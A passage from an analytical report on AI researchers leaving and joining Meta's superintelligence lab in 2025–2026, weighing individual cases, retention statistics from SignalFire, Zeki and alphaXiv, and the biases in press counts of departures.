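The same offer could therefore be worth $750 million at the day's price and $1.5 billion in a very good case. This might explain why the Journal's sources and Meta disagreed so strongly. Stone may also have meant that the reported terms were wrong. He disputed the reported figure but did not give another in the statement Axios quotes.

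Even in the best case, Tulloch would have needed to stay for six years to receive the full $1.5 billion. If the hypothetical shares had vested every quarter and the price had not changed, someone who left after 11 months would have received three of 24 instalments, worth about $94 million, or about a sixteenth of the $1.5 billion.

Tulloch's refusal became an example in a wider argument about what keeps people in a job. Management experts interviewed by Fortune (2025) in late August believed that competitive pay still mattered, but that culture, empathetic leadership and good relations among colleagues had more influence than most people would imagine. Neither Tulloch nor any of the others who had reportedly refused huge packages agreed to talk to Fortune, so the experts were interpreting his decision as outsiders.

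About six weeks later, Tulloch joined Meta. He told his colleagues at Thinking Machines on a Friday in October, according to the Journal report that The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* summarises. A spokesperson for the start-up said that he had "decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons", as Calcalist's *The $1.5 billion engineer* reports. His final pay is not public, though Calcalist's headline suggests that he received the disputed sum. Meta may have improved the offer, or his circumstances may have changed while the money stayed the same. His earlier refusal and later acceptance are therefore both weak evidence about whether pay mattered to him.

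### Tulloch's exit and destination

At Meta, Tulloch worked in TBD Lab. On his website, he described the job only as "working on superintelligence". He told colleagues on Wednesday, 9 September 2026, that he was leaving, one day after Meta launched the Muse agent and about 11 months after he joined.

Albergotti reported, citing a source, that Tulloch had waited for the launch before leaving. He may have stayed out of loyalty to the team, to see the work finished, or to collect a bonus tied to the launch, though none of the reports mentions a bonus. Tulloch did not respond to the Journal's request for comment, and Meta declined to comment on his departure.

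Reports from that week differ on where Tulloch was going, mainly because they appeared at different times. Albergotti wrote on Wednesday that Tulloch's plans were unclear. The Journal's first report, which 凤凰网科技 relayed early the next morning Beijing time, said he had not told colleagues what he would do next. On Thursday, the Journal reported that he was joining Anthropic. TNW names the reporters as Erin Woo and Meghan Bobrowsky and says they relied on people familiar with the situation. Newsquawk, a financial news service, carries the same report under the headline *Meta (META) AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving to go to Anthropic*.

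Anthropic is therefore the best-supported destination for Tulloch. The earlier accounts did not name one. However, neither Meta nor Anthropic had confirmed the move when TNW published, and Tulloch's website still listed him at TBD Lab on Thursday. The listing is only slight evidence against the Journal's report, because people often update such pages long after they change jobs.

InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026) adds that Tulloch will work on performance and inference, which means making training more efficient and improving how finished models handle users' requests. This would suit his experience of training large models. But InternetUA took the story from another site and gives no source for this detail, so it is less certain than the move itself.

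Tulloch may not have given up much money by leaving. TNW reported in August that Anthropic paid the highest salaries in the industry, so it could make up for at least some unvested Meta shares. If he did go to Anthropic, Meta lost him to a direct competitor, whereas Yu left to start something of his own.

Researchers often moved between labs that summer, and Meta also gained staff. Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, left OpenAI for Meta in August, and five of the start-up's founding members had joined Meta in the spring. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to start a company. In the week Tulloch resigned, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI labs were gambling with people's lives.

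### Bansal's case beside the others

Bansal stayed longer than any of these five. He left in November 2026 to pursue new research, and of the reasons the others gave, Yu's is the closest to his.

| Researcher | Joined Meta | Work there | Time at Meta | Reported pay | Stated reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avi Verma | Summer 2025 | Wider MSL | Under a month | None | None | OpenAI |
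| Ethan Knight | Summer 2025 | TBD Lab | Under a month | None | None | OpenAI |
| Rishabh Agarwal | April 2025 | Wider MSL | About 4 months | None | "A different kind of risk" | Start-up |
| Jiahui Yu | June 2025 | TBD Lab, multimodal models | 14 months | $100 million, a guess by 智东西 | A neglected problem crucial to humanity's future | His own company |
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025, for the second time | TBD Lab | 11 months | Refused up to $1.5 billion, a figure Meta disputes; final pay undisclosed | None | Anthropic, according to the Journal |
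| Trapit Bansal | Mid-2025 | Muse models | 16 months | $100 million, unconfirmed | New research | New research |

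## How many researchers Meta has lost and how many it has hired

Bansal, Yu, Tulloch and the recruits who left in the first summer are well known partly because they left, so their cases can't show how many others stayed. A better group to look at is the eleven researchers Zuckerberg named as new recruits in his founding memo of 30 June 2025, before anyone knew who would stay.

### The eleven researchers in the memo

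At least two of the eleven had left by early December 2026.

| Researcher | Came from | Publicly known exit |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | November 2026 |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | None known |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | None known |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | None known |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | None known |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | None known |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | None known |
| Johan Schalkwyk | The start-up Sesame, earlier Google | None known |
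| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | None known |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | August 2026 |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | None known |

The retention rate after 17 months is at most 9/11, or 82%, which assumes the other nine are all still at Meta. Meta doesn't publish a list of its researchers, so outsiders couldn't tell if someone had resigned quietly. Each unreported exit would lower the rate by nine points.

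Eleven people are also too few to reveal much about how well Meta keeps its recruits. Suppose each of them had the same chance p of staying for 17 months, whatever the others did. The probability that exactly k of them stay is

P(k) = C(11, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(11 − k)

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from eleven. If p were 60%, nine or more would still stay about 12% of the time. If p were 95%, nine or fewer would stay about 10% of the time. Neither result would be very surprising, so the count can hardly distinguish a lab that loses 40% of such recruits from one that loses 5%. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 98%.

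Even that range is too narrow, because colleagues influence one another. Gurman and Wagner (2025), in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*, reported that Yu, Bi, Zhao and Ren signed with Meta on the same Friday. People who arrive together may also leave together. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that one major departure can set off others.

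Zuckerberg also chose whom to name. eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* points out that he omitted Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai, whom Meta had also just hired. He did not name Verma or Knight either, and both have since left. Adding only those two would lower the retention rate to 9 out of 13, or 69%, but picking extra people because they left would bias the test.

The upper limit on retention is similar for a larger group. *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs amid ongoing reorganization* (Silberling, 2025) reports that Meta hired more than 50 researchers from competitors that summer. At least five of the summer's recruits have since left: Verma, Knight, Pang, Yu and Bansal. If Meta hired exactly 50, at most 90% remain. The true figure is likely lower, because less prominent recruits probably left without press coverage.

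### alphaXiv's count of more than 200 departures

alphaXiv, a start-up that helps engineers find and compare research papers, puts the number of researchers who have left Meta at more than 200. It is unclear whether this covers MSL alone or the whole company, when the count begins, and whether it includes people Meta dismissed.

The loss rate depends on whether departures are compared with all staff or only with researchers. If 200 people left a division of 3,000 over 17 months, Meta lost about 7% of them, which is very low for a technology company. But many of those 3,000 were engineers, managers and product staff. If only 600 were researchers, a hypothetical number, the same 200 departures would be equal to a third of that number.

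Dismissals could account for a good part of the researchers Meta has lost. In October 2025, Wang told staff that Meta would cut about 600 jobs from MSL, roughly a fifth of the division, which was consistent with his principle of talent density. Researchers who lost their jobs that month did leave Meta, but their departures are not evidence that Meta failed to keep people it wanted.

The count also depends on how alphaXiv identified the researchers. If it relied on the affiliations printed on papers, it would miss people in TBD Lab who publish little, and it might include interns and visiting academics whose positions were temporary.

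alphaXiv also has something to gain from a striking number. Fast AI Jobs lists it as a seed-stage company, founded in 2024, with $7 million in funding and three open positions. Publicity is valuable to a company of that size, and it hires from some of the same pool of engineers as Meta. That is no reason to think that the count is wrong, but it can't be used as a retention rate without a period and a total.

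### Comparisons with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks where technology workers move. It measured the share of employees still at a company at the end of their second year. Meta's share was 64%, the lowest of the four companies compared.

SignalFire and Zeki, a firm that compiles data on technical talent, have also published how many people a company hires for every one who leaves. OODA Loop gives SignalFire's ratios from the summer of 2025, and Fortune (2026) gives Zeki's.

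| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per departure (SignalFire) | Researchers and advanced engineers hired per departure, 2025 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 for all of Google | – |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 |

SignalFire's retention rates don't measure MSL. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the employees counted joined between 2021 and early 2023, so the two years over which their retention was measured ended before Zuckerberg founded the division. Meta's rate also covers many kinds of employees across a huge company. Meta laid off thousands of people in 2022 and 2023, which may have lowered its rate.

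Still, the figures can be used as a rough comparison for the eleven recruits. If people leave at a steady pace, a two-year retention rate of R implies a rate of R^(17/24) after 17 months. That gives 73% for Meta, 75% for OpenAI, 84% for DeepMind and 85% for Anthropic. The eleven recruits' rate, 82% or less, would fall among these. But its confidence interval includes all four rates, and people with large unvested share grants may not leave at a steady pace.

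The ratio of hires to departures doesn't measure the share of researchers a lab loses. Suppose one lab has 1,000 researchers, hires 300 and loses 100 in a year, while another has 200, hires 180 and loses 60. Both have a ratio of three to one, but the first lost 10% of its original number and the second lost 30%. A company can raise its ratio by hiring faster without getting better at keeping people, and Meta was hiring very fast in the summer of 2025.

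SignalFire and Zeki give very different figures for Anthropic, partly because they count different jobs over different periods. Both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third, so the order is more believable than the size of the gaps between the companies.

SignalFire invests in start-ups, which compete with large companies for staff, so it benefits when people think start-ups are good places to work. Its results do not always favour start-ups, however. In August 2025, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) used SignalFire's data to rank Meta first among the large technology companies. Zeki also has a commercial interest, since its data is worth more to customers who worry about losing staff.

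### The layoffs and reassignments of 2026

Meta carried out another, much broader reorganisation in the spring of 2026. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Meta laid off 10% of its staff in May, while revenue and profit were at record highs. He also reports that it moved about 20–30% of its software engineers to data labelling with almost no notice. Data labelling means writing, rating or correcting the examples a model learns from. Companies often hire outside contractors for it, so an experienced engineer may see the transfer as a demotion.

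*Meta's top AI product executive is leaving the company* (The News International, 2026) cites a Reuters report describing a restructuring around AI agents. The restructuring included a programme called "AI for Work", so Meta's stated aim was at least partly to change how its own staff worked. The programme's head of product, Emily Dalton Smith, resigned in June after only a few months in the job.

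Gergely gives a narrower explanation, that Meta wanted to restart its work on coding models and release Muse Spark. The first version of Muse Spark came out before the layoffs, so he probably means version 1.1, which did improve at programming. His explanation doesn't show that Meta needed to reassign so many people, and he considers the whole episode a self-inflicted mistake.

Many engineers began to look for other jobs, including some Meta had neither laid off nor moved. One infrastructure engineer told Gergely that they had started interviewing before the layoffs because they thought they had a 50% chance of losing their job. They kept it and turned down two offers after getting a supportive new manager, but left for a start-up a month later.

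Meta then began to pay senior engineers to withdraw their resignations, which Gergely says it had not done before. The offers ranged from $400,000 to more than $1 million in shares, generally vesting over three years. Gergely confirmed three cases in which Meta offered more than $1 million to an engineer who had an offer from Anthropic. Two of the engineers declined and left. The third accepted, then moved to Anthropic a month later and gave up the grant.

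In another case, an engineer whom Meta had moved to data labelling was ready to take a pay cut to join Google. Meta's retention grant mainly raised the engineer's pay at Google, because it gave the engineer a figure to bargain with and Google raised its offer above it.

Gergely spoke to seven senior engineers who had resigned, and people who resign are more likely than contented colleagues to talk to a journalist. His account is good evidence of what some of them went through, but not of how many left. Most of the engineers he describes also worked outside the small group that builds Meta's models. The layoffs matter here mainly because they inflate any company-wide count of departures in 2026 and may have led some researchers to conclude that Meta was a less secure place to work.

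### The senior exits of autumn 2026

Three senior people announced their departures or became known to have left between September and November:

- Manohar Paluri announced in September that he was leaving after 14 years. He had held leadership roles in the Llama organisation and in applied media research at MSL. He co-founded Warp Sciences, a drug-discovery company that has raised $215 million, according to Ramesh (2026), in *Indian American AI executive leaves Meta to co-found drug discovery startup*.
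- Rohit Patel, a director in MSL, left after eight years to found Ndoc, which is developing an AI-based alternative to programs such as Word and Excel.
- Santosh Janardhan, who ran Meta's infrastructure, said in November that he would step down after more than 17 years. He will not leave until early 2027 and is to advise Meta on its data centres in the meantime, as Quasim (2026), in *Meta's infrastructure chief Janardhan to step down after 17 years*, reports.

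All three had been at Meta for years when Zuckerberg founded MSL and did not join through his hiring campaign, so their exits don't show whether very large offers keep people. Patel and Janardhan held management posts. Paluri is harder to classify as a researcher or an executive, because he joined as a computer vision researcher in 2012 and helped set up FAIR before he became an executive.

News reports often list such people alongside researchers. Press.pl's *Rohit Patel przestał być dyrektorem Meta AI. Od Zuckerberga odchodzą kolejne osoby*, a short Polish article about Patel, names Tulloch, Dalton Smith and Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as other important losses. Of these three, only Tulloch trained models. Losing an infrastructure chief can badly hurt an AI lab because its researchers depend on the data centres, but Meta had already hired Janardhan's successor, Dave Brown,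 who joined earlier in 2026 after nearly 19 years at Amazon.

### Arrivals at Meta and departures from its rivals

Meta kept hiring prominent researchers while others left. Luke Metz joined MSL in the last week of August 2026, ten days after Yu announced his exit, and reports to Wang. According to Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, he left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found Thinking Machines Lab and returned to OpenAI earlier in 2026. Metz is a valuable recruit, but he has changed labs three times in two years and may be hard to keep.

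The Next Web (2026) reports that by April 2026, five founding members of Thinking Machines had joined Meta, three had gone to OpenAI and one to xAI. Of the researchers and advanced engineers Zeki tracked leaving Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Wang's team also grew. An organisation chart that The Information updated in January 2026 shows nearly 30 leaders and researchers reporting to him, and by October he had more than 200 direct reports. Some probably moved from elsewhere in Meta and some probably replaced people who had left, so the increase is not a count of new hires, but it would be unlikely if the lab were emptying out.

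Rival labs lost people of at least equal standing. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left Google DeepMind within days of each other. Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, went to OpenAI. Less than two years earlier, Google had paid more than $2 billion for a deal that brought him and some of his team back from a start-up. Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins, went to Anthropic. Jeff Dean left Google in August.

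Zeki's figures suggest that these exits were part of a longer decline in hiring relative to departures. DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026.

xAI fared much worse. Half of its founding team had left by February 2026, as Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported. The Information later found that every co-founder except Elon Musk had gone, and that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on its Grok models had left since SpaceX bought the company in February. Some of them resigned and others lost their jobs, and Meta was among the companies that hired them. Compared with xAI's founders, the eleven in Zuckerberg's memo have been fairly loyal, though they have also had less time to leave.

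Meta has one disadvantage against OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both preparing to sell shares to the public. A researcher who joins either company beforehand can hope for a larger gain than Meta's shares, which have traded since 2012, are likely to offer. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that, besides pay, researchers care about computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and freedom to follow their own technical approach.

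The ratio of hires to departures doesn't measure how much departures disrupt a lab's work. A new researcher has to learn how the lab's systems work, and a team that has worked together for years may lose more than one person's share of its output when someone leaves. Meta could hire three people for each one it loses and still delay a model if the person who left was running an important part of it.

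### Why press reports exaggerate the share who leave

Researchers who resign often announce it, and reporters write about it that day, but there is usually nothing to report when a researcher stays. Suppose a lab hires 50 researchers and ten of them leave. If reporters cover eight of the ten departures and mention two of the 40 people who stayed, 80% of the researchers a reader sees named will have left, although the true share is 20%.

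The number of exits may be higher than the press suggests, because reporters miss lesser-known people. In August 2025, Business Insider found that at least eight employees, most of them long-serving, had left MSL within its first two months, according to a summary by TipRanks. Meta replied that "some attrition is normal for any organization of this size". Eight people are about 0.3% of the division, so Meta's point was reasonable even if the real number was several times larger.

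Counting reported moves more systematically doesn't remove these problems. Keenable, which makes an AI search tool, has published several machine-made lists of researchers who moved between leading labs. *Meta pulled 19 of 46 tracked frontier-lab researchers* lists 19 arrivals at Meta and seven departures between January 2025 and August 2026. *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* covers the same months and fewer labs but lists 26 arrivals. *Meta drew the largest share of reported frontier-lab researcher moves since 2025* lists only eight arrivals. The lists demonstrate what the company's tool can do, and their different totals show how much a count of news stories depends on which stories the tool finds.

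The counts vary partly because reports place the same move in different months. Keenable's *Meta's mid-2025 raid on OpenAI is the biggest corridor* contains 52 records, but it lists nine researchers more than once for this reason. Axios reported in June 2026 that Barret Zoph, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, was leaving OpenAI, while 凤凰网科技 dated his exit to August. Unless someone checks, his resignation could be counted twice.

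All of these lists also leave out anyone who doesn't move to another listed lab, so a founder such as Yu would not count as a departure in any of them.
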